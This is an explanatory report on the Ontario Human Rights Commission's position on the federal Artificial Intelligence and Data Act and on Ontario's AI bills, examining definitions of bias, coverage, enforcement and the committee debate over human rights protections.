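# The Ontario Human Rights Commission and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

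## The federal bill, the Commission and the missing submission

The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) is a provincial agency that promotes human rights and works against systemic discrimination. It acts under Ontario's Human Rights Code (the Code), which bans discrimination in employment, housing, services, contracts and union membership. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a Canadian federal bill to regulate AI in the private sector, but it never passed. The government introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, whose other parts dealt with consumer privacy and a tribunal for privacy cases. Bill C-27's entry on the parliamentary tracking site openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), shows it in committee from 24 April 2023, in a session of Parliament that ended in January 2025. The committee was the House of Commons Standing Committee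 on Industry and Technology (INDU).

The Commission reputedly made a submission on AIDA to INDU around 2023 or 2024. Searches in English and French found no copy, and the Commission's accounts of its AI work do not mention one. Its annual report for April 2023 to March 2024, *Fostering a Human Rights Culture in Ontario* (2024), covers a joint statement on AI and a submission on an Ontario employment bill. The next annual report, *Cultivating a Culture of Dignity and Respect* (2025), covers an impact assessment tool and a submission on Ontario's Bill 194, a law on AI in the public sector. In that submission, *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector* (2024), the Commission described its earlier AI work to the minister and listed nothing on AIDA.

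These omissions are some evidence that the Commission made no submission, because it did report its other dealings with the federal Parliament. Its 2023–24 report described its appearance before one Senate committee in April 2023 and its advice to another that spring, so a brief to a House committee on a major bill would have belonged there too. However, in its *Submission of the OHRC to the UN Human Rights Committee*, written in early 2026, the Commission said that after May 2023 it had "actively engaged with the provincial and federal government" on AI. The one federal item it named dates from 2025. The list of submissions on the Commission's website is incomplete, so it proves little either way. INDU's own list would settle the question. The committee had published the briefs it received by 5 April 2024, the date of the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Understanding Bill C-27 from the INDU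 Committee review* (2024). Without that list, the submission may exist but has not been found, and nobody can responsibly attribute a recommendation to it.

The Commission did comment on the bill once, in a brief passage of a joint statement with the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), which oversees privacy and access to information in the province. They issued the statement in May 2023, about a month after Bill C-27 went to committee. In the French text, the *Déclaration commune*, the two bodies cited AIDA and the European Union's proposed AI law as examples of a worldwide effort to regulate. They said that neither would apply to Ontario's public sector and concluded that Ontario had to develop its own framework, with clear and binding rules.

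That remark is about jurisdiction. The two bodies used the gap in the federal bill to support a demand on the provincial government. They did not assess AIDA's definitions, duties or enforcement there, so the remark is not evidence that they supported or opposed the bill.

### What AIDA would have required

As introduced, AIDA applied to activities "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce". This wording follows the Canadian constitution, which gives Parliament power over such trade and leaves most business within a province to the province. Within those limits, the bill covered anyone who designed or developed an AI system, made one available for use or managed its operation, as well as anyone who processed data about human activities for these purposes.

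The bill did not apply to "government institutions" as defined in the federal Privacy Act, which include federal departments and agencies, the federal police and the border service. It also excluded products and services under the direction of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* described the bill as covering only the federal private sector, and called for the framework to cover government institutions too. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a national organisation for gender equality, made the same request in its brief to INDU, citing high error rates and serious breaches of marginalised people's rights where police and border agencies use AI.

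AIDA's test was whether an activity formed part of trade across a border. A company in Quebec selling recruitment software to shops in Ontario would plausibly have come under it, although neither the company nor the shops are federally regulated in the usual sense. The label "federal private sector" is therefore convenient but slightly misleading, because it suggests businesses that Ottawa regulates anyway, such as banks and airlines.

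The bill's definition of "harm" covered only what happens to an individual: injury to body or mind, damage to property, or economic loss. LEAF objected in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the proposal did not recognise the collective harms that AI can cause.

The bill addressed discrimination through the term "biased output". This meant any content, decision, recommendation or prediction from an AI system that "adversely differentiates" in relation to an individual, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a prohibited ground. The grounds were those in the Canadian Human Rights Act, the federal anti-discrimination law, alone or in combination. The term excluded output meant to prevent or reduce a disadvantage that a group suffers on those grounds. For example, a system designed to widen access for disabled applicants would not have counted as biased for doing so.

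In AIDA's definition of biased output, "indirectly" covers systems that never process a person's race but score people by postal code, where postal code stands in for race. "In combination" covers a system that treats a Black woman worse than both Black men and white women. "Without justification" narrows the definition by allowing a defence. In ordinary human rights law, tribunals and courts have worked out over decades what justifies a rule with discriminatory effects. AIDA allowed the federal cabinet to decide by regulation what counted as justification for biased output, so much of the bill's protection against discrimination would have depended on rules that nobody had yet written.

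The same was true of the class of systems to which most duties attached. The bill called them "high-impact systems" and left the criteria to regulations, as *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) sets out in a comparison with the European approach, which its authors considered stricter. A person responsible for an AI system would first have had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, the duties followed in a sequence that resembles ordinary product-safety management:

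- take measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output;
- monitor whether people follow those measures and whether they work;
- keep records;
- publish a description of the system;
- notify the government of material harm.

The first of these duties required a developer to guard against both harm and biased output in advance, but the last required it to notify the government only of "material harm". If a screening tool ranked thousands of older applicants slightly lower, each applicant's loss might be too small or too hard to trace to count as material, and the developer would not have had to notify the government.

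The bill made a minister responsible for enforcement, by default the Minister of Industry, who could name a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to help. The minister could order a company to hand over records if there were reasonable grounds to suspect biased output, and could order an audit or corrective measures if a breach of the duties seemed likely. But the minister could order someone to stop using a system only if there was a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that breached the duties could be fined up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. Heavier penalties applied to a few separate crimes, such as knowingly releasing a system that causes serious injury, but discrimination was not among them.

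The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wanted a commissioner who would answer to Parliament and an independent tribunal that would impose penalties. Its concern is understandable, since the industry minister's job includes promoting the industry. For human rights purposes, it matters at least as much that AIDA gave no complaint procedure to people affected by an AI system. Someone who lost a job or a flat because of biased output could have reported it to the minister and hoped for an investigation, but would have had to turn to human rights law for a remedy of their own.

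### What the Commission can and cannot do

Three separate bodies share the work of human rights law in Ontario. The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario hears and decides claims, and the Human Rights Legal Support Centre helps people who bring them. The Commission, which the province set up in 1961 as an arm's-length agency, deals with discrimination as a systemic problem. In *Informing Canada's renewed AI Strategy* (2025), the Commission said it does this by developing policies, conducting public inquiries and engaging in strategic litigation.

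A job applicant who believes that an employer's software rejected her because of her race takes the case to the Tribunal, normally within a year. The Commission no longer screens claims first. It may join a case that raises a wider issue, or start one itself. According to its submission to the UN committee, it filed an application in February 2020 against public service providers in Timmins, alleging discrimination against Indigenous patients. Its inquiry into anti-Black racism in the Toronto police took six years and ended in December 2023 with more than 100 recommendations. Its policies have no direct force as law, but the Tribunal frequently cites and applies them, so employers and public bodies have a practical reason to read them.

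The Commission can only advise on new legislation. Within Ontario it has some formal standing to do so. As it reminded the minister in its Bill 194 submission, a memorandum with the province's Attorney General gives it a meaningful part in developing government policies and programs. But the government can still ignore its advice. In August and September 2023, the Commission made two submissions to the ministry on police regulations. It reported that the draft regulations did not incorporate its recommendations on training or adequate policing. The Commission is also small, and spent about $5.4 million that year on all its work, which ranges from policing to early reading.

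The Ontario Human Rights Commission does not have even that standing in Ottawa. It describes commenting on provincial, federal and municipal draft laws as a regular part of its work, and Senate committees have heard from it, but on a federal bill it is one of many commenters. A submission on AIDA would have been routine, which makes the reports of one believable but is not evidence that one exists.

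### A provincial stake in a federal bill

In Canada, the human rights law that applies to an organisation depends on which government regulates it. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers federal bodies and federally regulated businesses, such as banks, airlines and telephone companies. The Code covers organisations under Ontario law: the provincial government, municipalities, hospitals, universities and most private employers, landlords and shops. The federal commission, unlike Ontario's, examines complaints from people who believe they have suffered discrimination and helps to settle them where it can (Canadian Human Rights Commission, 2026).

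This division does not depend on the technology. Suppose a bank and a supermarket in Toronto license the same program to sort job applications, and the program marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, many of whom have been ill. An applicant rejected by the bank has a claim under the federal Act, while one rejected by the supermarket has a claim under the Code. Neither statute specifically requires the firm that wrote the program to test it for bias before selling it.

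AIDA would have supplied duties of that kind whether federal or provincial human rights law bound the customer, because it regulated the system's maker and operator on the basis of trade. A provincial commission had good reason to care how well it did this, since an effective AIDA would have meant fewer discriminatory tools reaching Ontario's employers and landlords. The records it required might also have helped in individual cases, because a person who suspects software of discriminating usually cannot see how it reached its result. But the bill did not promise applicants access to those records, and the content of published descriptions was again left partly to regulations.

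AIDA defined bias by the federal list of prohibited grounds, which differs from Ontario's. The Code has 17 grounds, which the Commission sets out in its submission to the UN committee. They include citizenship and, in housing only, the receipt of public assistance. The federal list includes neither. A program that scores prospective tenants might rank people on social assistance lower. An Ontario landlord who turned a tenant away on that basis would risk breaching the Code, but the program's output would not have been "biased" under AIDA unless it also disadvantaged people on a federal ground such as disability or race, which in practice it often might. Its maker could therefore have fully met the federal duty on bias while selling Ontario landlords a product that exposed them to claims. Conversely, the federal list includes genetic characteristics, which are not a ground under the Code.

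The Code could not have fixed this by itself. It prevails over other Ontario laws unless they provide otherwise, but not over federal statutes. If Parliament had adopted a narrower definition of bias than Ontario's, the Tribunal would still have applied the Code to Ontario's landlords and employers, but neither it nor the Commission could have expanded what federal law required of the companies that build the systems. To do that, the Commission would have had to persuade the federal committee before the bill passed.

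This account of what was at stake is based on the two bodies of law and AIDA's wording. No known document shows the Commission making the argument about grounds or enforcement against AIDA itself. The only consequence the Commission drew was for the public sector, where the gap was wider. The Code already bound any Ontario ministry, hospital or police service that used AI to make decisions about people. But on the Commission and the IPC's May 2023 reading, AIDA as drafted would not have required any of those bodies to test such a system, publish a description of it or report what went wrong.

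## The duties the Commission asked Ontario to put into law, 2021–2024

The Commission asked Ontario for binding rules on public-sector AI before the federal bill existed. In 2021 the province was consulting on a Trustworthy AI Framework for its own use of AI, with three commitments: no AI in secret, AI use that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all Ontarians. The Commission replied on 14 June with its *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, which listed twelve actions. The first, on which most of the others depended, was for the province to turn the framework into legislation and regulations, and to be cautious with AI in high-risk services until it had.

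The Commission wanted this law to cover municipalities, police, health care, corrections and social assistance as well as ministries. It asked for a public catalogue of every AI system the government uses, explaining in plain language what each system does, what information it collects and what the government does to limit discriminatory effects. It also asked for strict limits on surveillance and biometric tools, an independent body to make sure audits for bias continue after launch, and a public process for hearing and remedying systemic problems.

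Two years later the Commission and the IPC issued their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023), which praised the 2021 framework as a foundation and named five matters that binding rules had to address: safety, privacy, accountability, transparency (including access to information) and human rights. In its 2024 submission on Bill 194, the Commission attributed six principles to the joint statement, adding that AI should be "valid and reliable". That principle was not on the 2023 list, although the two bodies had warned in 2023 about technologies that nobody evaluates properly before and after adoption. The addition is useful for a human rights body because a system can be private, well documented and open to inspection and still be wrong more often about one group than another.

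### Bill 149 and private employers

Most of the duties the Ontario Human Rights Commission asked for concerned government, but Bill 149, the employment bill, gave it a chance to ask for duties on private businesses. The bill would require employers to disclose in a public job posting that they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. In its February 2024 submission to a committee of the provincial legislature, the Commission called this a positive first step, but vague. It cited law professor Teresa Scassa's point that an employer could comply by putting the same sentence in every posting, saying that it might use AI, without telling applicants when or how.

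The Commission wanted job postings to state at which stages the employer uses AI, for what purpose, and what data on personal characteristics the system may use. It also wanted the rule to cover the whole hiring process, including the targeting of advertisements, because people cannot apply for a job that an algorithm never shows them. It had already dealt with ad targeting in 2019, when it and the federal commission urged Facebook to stop advertisers from excluding people by age or gender from advertisements for jobs, housing and credit. Facebook changed its advertising platform in December 2020.

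Disclosure alone would not make a system fair, so the Commission also asked that the bill require employers to:

- test a system before using it for compliance with Ontario's privacy and human rights laws, and publish the method and results;
- test it again regularly as the model changes;
- suspend it when it violates applicants' legal protections;
- keep information long enough for applicants to exercise their right of access to it;
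- tell applicants, on request, how the system used their personal information.

AIDA's duties to manage risk and keep records overlap with some of the duties the Commission proposed. Where they differ, the Commission's proposals are better for the applicant, because they would test the system against human rights law itself, make the result public, and let individuals make requests.

Some of the failures that the Commission cited would have been easy to catch. In one case, the United States government reached a settlement with an employer accused of using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The same job applications led to interviews once someone changed the birth dates, a check that an employer could run in an afternoon. The Commission also noted that more than half of the applications to the Human Rights Tribunal since 2019–20 concerned employment.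 It wanted the labour ministry to take and investigate complaints about AI in hiring, so that fewer people would need the Tribunal.

### What the Commission wanted in Bill 194

The province introduced Bill 194 in May 2024. The bill's short part on AI left nearly all the content to regulations. The Ontario Human Rights Commission made four groups of recommendations, and its Chief Commissioner, Patricia DeGuire, repeated the main points to a legislative committee in November.

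In the Act's preamble, the government said it believed that public-sector AI should be responsible, transparent, accountable and secure "while protecting privacy", but did not mention human rights. The Commission drafted a replacement that named the Code and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which binds governments. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties, so the Commission also wanted a human rights principle in the body of the Act. It modelled this request on Ontario's 2019 policing statute, which lists safeguarding Charter and Code rights among its principles.

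**Mandatory impact assessments.** The bill required public bodies to manage risk by taking the steps prescribed in regulations. The Commission wanted the Act itself to require that those steps include an assessment of the effects on Charter and Code rights. Public bodies would also have to disclose their use of AI and, as far as possible, the results of the assessments.

The Commission asked Ontario to put six principles in the statute, requiring AI to be valid and reliable, safe, privacy protective, transparent, accountable and human rights affirming. It also explained what these would mean in practice. Under transparency, for instance, a public body would publish indicators of the technology's reliability and safety, such as incident logs and the complaints it receives.

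**Explanations of individual decisions.** The Commission asked for explanations of both a system's overall logic and what it did in a particular case. It gave the example of a child welfare worker who receives an automated risk score and needs to know which variables went into it and how the system weighed them for that family. A general list of data types would not be enough. Public bodies would also have to keep the data long enough for people to use it, for instance in an application to the Tribunal.

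Explainability is probably the hardest of the requests to meet. A points-based score is easy to explain, but it may be impossible to explain accurately how a large neural network reached a particular decision. The Commission did not say what a public body should do in that case. But it wanted explainability requirements to apply before a public body could use a system, which implies that a body should not use a system it cannot explain for such decisions.

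Bill 194 allowed regulations to prohibit particular uses of AI. The Commission supported outright prohibitions, like those in the European Union's AI Act, but also asked what the government would do if a body kept using an unreliable, unsafe or unlawful system. It suggested ordering the body to pause the system, or setting stricter conditions on its testing and use. In the *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024), DeGuire also asked for policing and social assistance to be focus areas, alongside the schools, children's aid societies and hospitals that the bill already singled out.

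These recommendations do not include the 2021 request for an independent oversight body. The Law Commission of Ontario (2024), the province's law reform agency, did request one, proposing an AI commissioner who would answer to the legislature.

### Why the statute and not the regulations

The Commission considered its recommendations foundational and wanted them in the Act so that the regulations made under it would have to follow human rights principles. The Law Commission of Ontario argued that without guidance in the Act, nobody could be sure the regulations would address human rights at all, and Ontarians might have no chance to review or take part in the most important decisions.

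A reasonable argument for leaving such duties to regulation is that AI changes quickly, and a cabinet can amend a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a law. An entry in the policy database of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes Ontario's approach as a durable foundation whose requirements the government can refine as risks evolve (OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026)). But the Commission did not ask for technical detail in the statute. On explanations, it proposed that the Act should require the government to make regulations and should set their minimum content, which leaves the rest open to revision.

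### The cases behind the requests

The Ontario Human Rights Commission relied mostly on foreign examples and took the figures for them from press reports. According to the Commission, the Dutch tax authority wrongly investigated 20,000 families for child benefit fraud and made about 10,000 of them repay tens of thousands of euros each. Some people lost their jobs or went bankrupt. The authority's algorithm had singled people out because of their ethnicity or dual nationality, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The case shows large-scale direct discrimination by a public body. It is weaker evidence about algorithms alone, since the software selected people for scrutiny but the authority demanded the money. An impact assessment might have caught the use of nationality, but stopping the harm would also have required someone with the power to halt the repayment demands.

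The Commission reported that a Danish system for detecting welfare fraud led to approximately 50,000 investigations, of which 8 per cent ended in some form of punishment. About 46,000 did not, and the authorities suspended people's benefits while they investigated. The 8 per cent figure shows how much disruption the system caused for each case of fraud it found, but using it to show discrimination would require comparing groups, or at least knowing how often random checks find fraud. The evidence of discrimination is that, according to the Commission, Denmark's human rights and privacy authorities found that the system raised people's risk scores based on attributes such as race, family status and disability.

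Only one of the three cases, the Peel District School Board west of Toronto, is from Ontario. The board used an algorithm to vet prospective teachers, and a 2020 review for the education ministry found that the system picked candidates who resembled earlier successful hires. The Commission's Bill 149 submission stated that the system "had inappropriately screened out" qualified racialized candidates, but its 2021 submission said only that the system appeared to do so, and its Bill 194 submission said that it may have. The cautious wording deserves more trust, especially because Ena Chadha, who signed the 2021 submission as Chief Commissioner, was one of the three reviewers. The Commission did not say how many candidates the board lost this way.

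Even so, Peel is the most relevant of the three to Ontario's law. The system could reproduce the board's old preferences without race as an input, and the board used it even though the Code already applied to the board. That is the best argument the Commission had for duties that apply before a system goes into use.

### The impact assessment tool

While the legislature was considering Bill 194, the Commission and the Law Commission of Ontario published their own method for such an assessment. The *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024) is a questionnaire for public and private organisations to complete when they first develop the idea for a system, before they release it to outsiders, within 90 days of a material change, and every year.

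In Part A, the organisation assesses the system. It describes the system's purpose and determines whether the system is high risk, for example because it influences decisions in a field such as employment or housing. The organisation then tests a high-risk system for differential treatment on protected grounds, which includes searching for proxies. The tool's examples include gaps in work experience, which can be a proxy for being a woman, and competitive sports, which can be a proxy for being a man. No percentage of disparity counts as safe. If there is a difference in treatment, the organisation considers whether the law permits it, for instance because the system exists to help a disadvantaged group. After the organisation answers questions about accommodating disabled people and about children's interests, the system falls into one of six categories. For the most serious, the advice is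 to consider limiting or abandoning the system.

Part B has 33 questions about reducing the risks found in Part A. They cover internal responsibility, disclosure, data quality, explanations, consultation with affected communities, and testing.

The scoring rules for questions 21 and 22 contain errors. Question 21 asks whether the system's results have a negative effect on people's lives, and question 22 asks whether there is a justifiable reason for the differential treatment. A harmful system with no justification should get the worst rating, but taken literally, the printed rules place it among the lawful exceptions because a "yes" to question 21 is enough for that category. Under the note to question 22, the lack of a justifiable reason also counts as a sign that there is probably no discrimination. The surrounding explanations make the intended meaning clear enough, and a careful team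 would notice the errors. A government that wanted to make the tool compulsory would have to correct these errors first.

The Commission's AI impact assessment tool is voluntary for now, and completing it gives an organisation no protection from liability. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Ontario Human Rights Commission publishes Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Tool* (2025), advised organisations to consider confidentiality and legal privilege before they start. This is sensible advice for a client, since a completed form may record that an employer knew about a problem. But it discourages organisations from publishing their results, as the Commission had asked, and suggests that a voluntary scheme can be expected to reveal little.

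### What Ontario enacted

Bill 194 became law on 25 November 2024. The preamble to the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) still mentions privacy but not human rights. The bill put its AI provisions in a separate statute, the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024). That statute contains none of the six principles and does not require a human rights impact assessment.

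The Act provides for public information, accountability frameworks, risk management, human oversight and prohibited uses, all of which the Commission supported in some form. But these duties apply only to the public bodies, and in the circumstances, that regulations specify. The Act lets the minister issue directives to public bodies on cyber security but not on AI, so a ban on an AI system would have to be made by regulation. The Act also creates no private duty of care, and a public body's failure to comply does not invalidate its decisions. Where the Act conflicts with another statute, the other statute prevails, so the Act does not override the Code.

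These sections came into force on 29 January 2025 under the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). In March 2026 the province filed two regulations, on cyber security and on students' digital information. The law firm Hicks Morley noted in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) that the province had filed none on AI. In September 2026 the OECD still described the Act's effects as conditional on regulations being approved. As far as the public record shows, the Act's AI duties have been in force for well over a year without binding anyone. Ministries and provincial agencies must follow a separate government directive on responsible AI use, which the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page offers to other organisations only as a guide.

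The Commission preferred to have these duties in the statute because it worried that the regulations might neglect human rights. So far there are no AI regulations, which is a stronger reason for its preference than the one it gave.

Bill 149 also passed, and produced a narrower rule with more immediate effect. Employers must disclose in job postings their use of AI, which the province defined broadly by regulation. According to DLA Piper, that regulation would take effect on 1 January 2026. The duty does not include the testing, suspension and individual explanations that the Commission requested.

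### An illustration: the résumé screener

In an invented case, a private retailer in Ontario buys a résumé-screening system from a company in another province. The system was trained on the retailer's past hires, mostly men with unbroken careers, and it gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment. A woman who spent four years at home with her children applies for a job. She gets a low score, and nobody reads her application.

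She may have a good claim under the Code. Discrimination need not be intentional, and the retailer is responsible for a tool's effects even if another company built it, as the Ontario Human Rights Commission stressed in 2021. To defend the penalty for gaps, the retailer would have to meet a Supreme Court of Canada test, which the Commission summarised in its Bill 149 submission. The standard must be rationally connected to the job, the employer must have adopted it in good faith, and it must be reasonably necessary, meaning that accommodating her would cause undue hardship. The last part would be hard to prove for shop work. But she doesn't know that her years at home counted against her. The retailer now has to disclose in the posting that it uses AI, but it doesn't have to tell her about the penalty.

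Under AIDA as introduced, if the regulations had classed hiring tools as high-impact, the vendor would have had to assess and reduce the risk of biased output, and the retailer would have had duties as the system's operator. Sex and family status are federal grounds of discrimination, so a competent assessment might have removed the penalty before the sale. If the assessment failed, she would be back at the Tribunal with the same lack of evidence, because AIDA offered her neither an explanation nor a remedy.

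If the duties the Commission requested were added to the Code, the posting would tell her that software scores résumés and which personal data it may use. The retailer would have to test the system before using it and publish the results, and a comparison of men's and women's scores would probably expose the problem. If the retailer went ahead anyway, it would have to suspend the system once the system violated her rights. She could also ask how the system had used her information, and the answer should mention the gap. That answer would not prove that the system disadvantages women in general, but the published test results might.

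These duties would have fallen on the retailer, which did not build the system and may be unable to examine it. A small employer with few applicants might not have enough data for a meaningful test. It would depend on the vendor to examine the system and to supply enough data, and AIDA was the law that would have bound the vendor.

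## The argument over human rights in the House committee, 2022–2025

The rights groups that wrote to INDU agreed that companies making and selling AI systems needed legal duties to prevent discrimination. They doubted AIDA's duties went far enough, and several wanted Parliament to start again. LEAF's September 2023 brief, *Submission to The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on Bill C-27* (Kim and Thomasen, 2023), proposed replacement wording for much of the Act. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) sent a brief a day later. The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, consulted more than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry before it wrote to the committee. None of these groups spoke for the Ontario Human Rights Commission, although some of their requests resemble what it asked of Ontario.

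The government responded most fully on 28 November 2023, when the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent INDU a package of amendments. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), explained them in an accompanying guide. Most of the briefs came earlier and addressed either the bill as introduced or an outline of the changes that the minister had sent in October.

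### Harm to individuals and to groups

AIDA covered only harm to an individual. Kim and Thomasen wanted to add harm to an "identifiable group", and damage to property that a group owns collectively. They described an American eating disorder association that used a chatbot to replace its helpline staff, who had recently voted to unionise. The staff lost their income, and an activist who tried the chatbot reported that it recommended the same things that had led to her eating disorder. AIDA could have covered each of these harms separately, but not the effect on the workers as a group.

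The Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) added that some harm is hard to prove for one person and shows up only across a population. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*, the journalist Erica Ifill called the definition of harm so "specific, siloed and individualized" that it left the legislation effectively toothless.

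The point about proof is the strongest of these for discrimination. A rejected applicant cannot tell from her own score whether the software is unfair, but comparing thousands of scores might show it. However, AIDA's separate duty on biased output already required companies to look for that risk, which they could hardly do without comparing groups. LEAF's amendment would have gone much further. The brief's examples include free AI-generated art that devalues the work of artists generally. On that reading, almost any successful automation could cause economic loss to an identifiable group, and it is hard to see how a regulator would enforce a duty to mitigate that loss.

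The minister left the definition of harm unchanged. He instead added wider effects to the provision that let the cabinet change the list of high-impact uses. When changing the list, the cabinet would have had to consider effects on Canadian society and on rights in international human rights treaties, as well as the social and economic circumstances of the people who might suffer those effects. This only partly met the objection, because the cabinet would have used those factors to decide what to regulate, but companies would not have had to apply them when assessing their own products.

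### What counted as bias

The CCLA objected to the words "without justification" in the definition of biased output. In *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27*, Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv (2023) found it difficult to imagine anything that could justify such output. They asked Parliament to delete the words, along with the cabinet's power to define justification by regulation.

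Deleting the words would have made AIDA stricter than human rights law, which lets a trucking company reject applicants who cannot see well enough to drive safely, even though this disadvantages people with a disability. The association's second request was sounder. Without the cabinet's power, courts would presumably have relied on the meaning justification already has in human rights cases, and companies could not have lobbied for a list of approved excuses. The amendments changed neither provision.

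Kim and Thomasen worried instead that companies could use proxies to escape AIDA's definition. They cited a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and to favour words common in male engineers' résumés. A company might argue that such a system responds to words rather than sex. The argument would probably have failed, because the definition covered indirect differentiation, but naming proxies in the text could have settled the question without litigation. LEAF also wanted the definition to cover other grounds that deepen inequality, such as poverty. The definition did not include these grounds, and the minister did not add them.

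### Which systems the duties covered

LEAF wanted to abolish the high-impact category. If duties apply only to some systems, a company has a reason to describe its own as exempt, and much of the recorded bias in AI arose in settings that the developer had not anticipated. Kim and Thomasen proposed duties for every system, with lighter ones for simple or low-risk uses. The CCLA proposed keeping several tiers, but defining them in the statute and having an independent assessor assign each system to one. The Dais and its partner asked for a minimum list in the Act, factors for adding to it, and bans on the most dangerous uses.

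The government accepted the idea of a list. Under the amendments, a system would be high-impact if one of its intended uses fell into any of seven classes:

- employment decisions, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal;
- decisions on whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority;
- biometric identification without consent, and the use of biometrics to assess behaviour or state of mind;
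- moderating and ranking content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that other law already regulates;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
- assistance to police and other peace officers.

According to the guide, the first two classes were meant to apply the Canadian Human Rights Act's protections against discrimination to AI. The guide mentioned redlining, which is withholding services from people because of their neighbourhood. A résumé screener would therefore have been high-impact without any further regulation. The list did not include housing, which human rights statutes usually treat separately from services, so a tenant-screening program would have been covered only if renting out an apartment counted as providing a service.

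An industry letter to the committee, *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), made the opposite complaint, objecting to the word "services" for the second class. The objection has some force, because the class could include software that sets the price of a haircut or decides which customer gets the next taxi. The department answered that a low-risk use within a class would need correspondingly little mitigation.

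In February 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft warned that the bill would deter Canadians from productive uses of AI, according to The Logic's *Tech giants to Ottawa* (2024). At the hearing that week, several of the four still wanted AIDA passed quickly. IT World Canada's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada* reported that they asked for clearer definitions but also for more of the rules to be left to regulations. That flexibility suits companies whose products change every few months, but the CCLA considered it a defect because a cabinet can weaken a regulation without a vote in Parliament.

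Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher who had worked on the Dais's proposals, testified in early 2024 that the list was "far from enough". She asked for prohibitions on systems that exploit vulnerable groups, like those in the European Union's AI Act. The amendments contained no such prohibitions, but they did respond to the concern about companies classifying their own products. They let the AI and Data Commissioner demand a company's assessment and state in writing whether the Commissioner agreed with it.

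### Government bodies

LEAF proposed deleting the section of AIDA that excluded government institutions. Its brief described two Somali refugees who lost their status after officials compared their photographs with those of two Kenyan citizens. The refugees alleged that the border agency had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. The government, citing the Privacy Act, refused to explain how it had obtained the comparison. In 2022 the Federal Court found the decision to remove the refugees' status unreasonable.

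The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) focused on the exclusion for defence and intelligence agencies. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023), its national coordinator, Tim McSorley, pointed out that a private company could build a tool for those agencies without assessing it for harm or bias. He also asked what would happen if somebody leaked the tool or sold it abroad.

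The government replied that the Charter binds public institutions to stricter human rights obligations than private firms have, and that federal departments must follow a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also stressed that AIDA would bind the companies that supply public bodies. A vendor would have to meet the Act's requirements before selling a high-impact system across a provincial border to a police force, court or health authority.

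That answer is better than the critics acknowledged, because duties on vendors could have kept a facial recognition product that fails on dark-skinned women off the market before any police force bought it. But those duties could not have stopped a force from using an accurate product on the wrong people, and Kim and Thomasen warned that more accurate surveillance may not help communities that police already watch too closely. The directive was a weak substitute because, according to The Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, it did not cover a department's internal activities, such as hiring, and was not legally enforceable. Sam Andrey of The Dais told the committee that this created a double standard, because the Act would regulate the private developers of police and health systems but not the public servants operating them.

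The exclusions stayed in the bill. LEAF conceded that more would be needed even if they were removed, because AIDA rested on Parliament's power over trade. Ontario would have had to legislate for its own police and hospitals in any case, as the OHRC and the IPC had said.

### The argument that human rights law already applies

The government cited existing human rights law as a reason not to apply AIDA to public bodies. For private companies, the department acknowledged that laws such as the Canadian Human Rights Act covered the listed activities "to some degree", but argued that AIDA would fill the gaps by requiring companies to manage risks in advance. Without such duties, according to the guide, AI could have "pervasive but hidden effects" on historically marginalised groups.

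Critics argued against relying on existing law for similar reasons. Konikoff and colleagues wrote that people cannot complain about a process they do not understand or do not know is in use. LEAF added that those who do find out may fear reprisals or lack the money to pursue a claim. The government largely agreed with its critics on this, which makes its position on its own departments harder to defend, because a hidden effect is no easier to detect when a department causes it and a Charter claim also comes after the damage.

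The amendments would also have required the cabinet, before adding or removing a class of high-impact systems, to consider whether another federal or provincial statute already regulated those uses adequately. The aim was to avoid duplication, as with medical devices. But the wording would also have allowed a later cabinet to remove hiring from the list on the ground that human rights codes such as Ontario's already prohibit discrimination in employment. Nothing indicates that the government intended this, and the guide's reasoning suggests the opposite.

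### The commissioner

As introduced, AIDA left the commissioner dependent on the industry minister, who also promotes the AI industry. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy preferred that Parliament appoint the commissioner or, failing that, cabinet, which appoints Canada's Competition Commissioner. They also wanted the commissioner to hear complaints and to audit companies before anything had gone wrong. The original bill let a company conduct its own audit or hire the auditor, and the two organizations cited research showing that audits are poor when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

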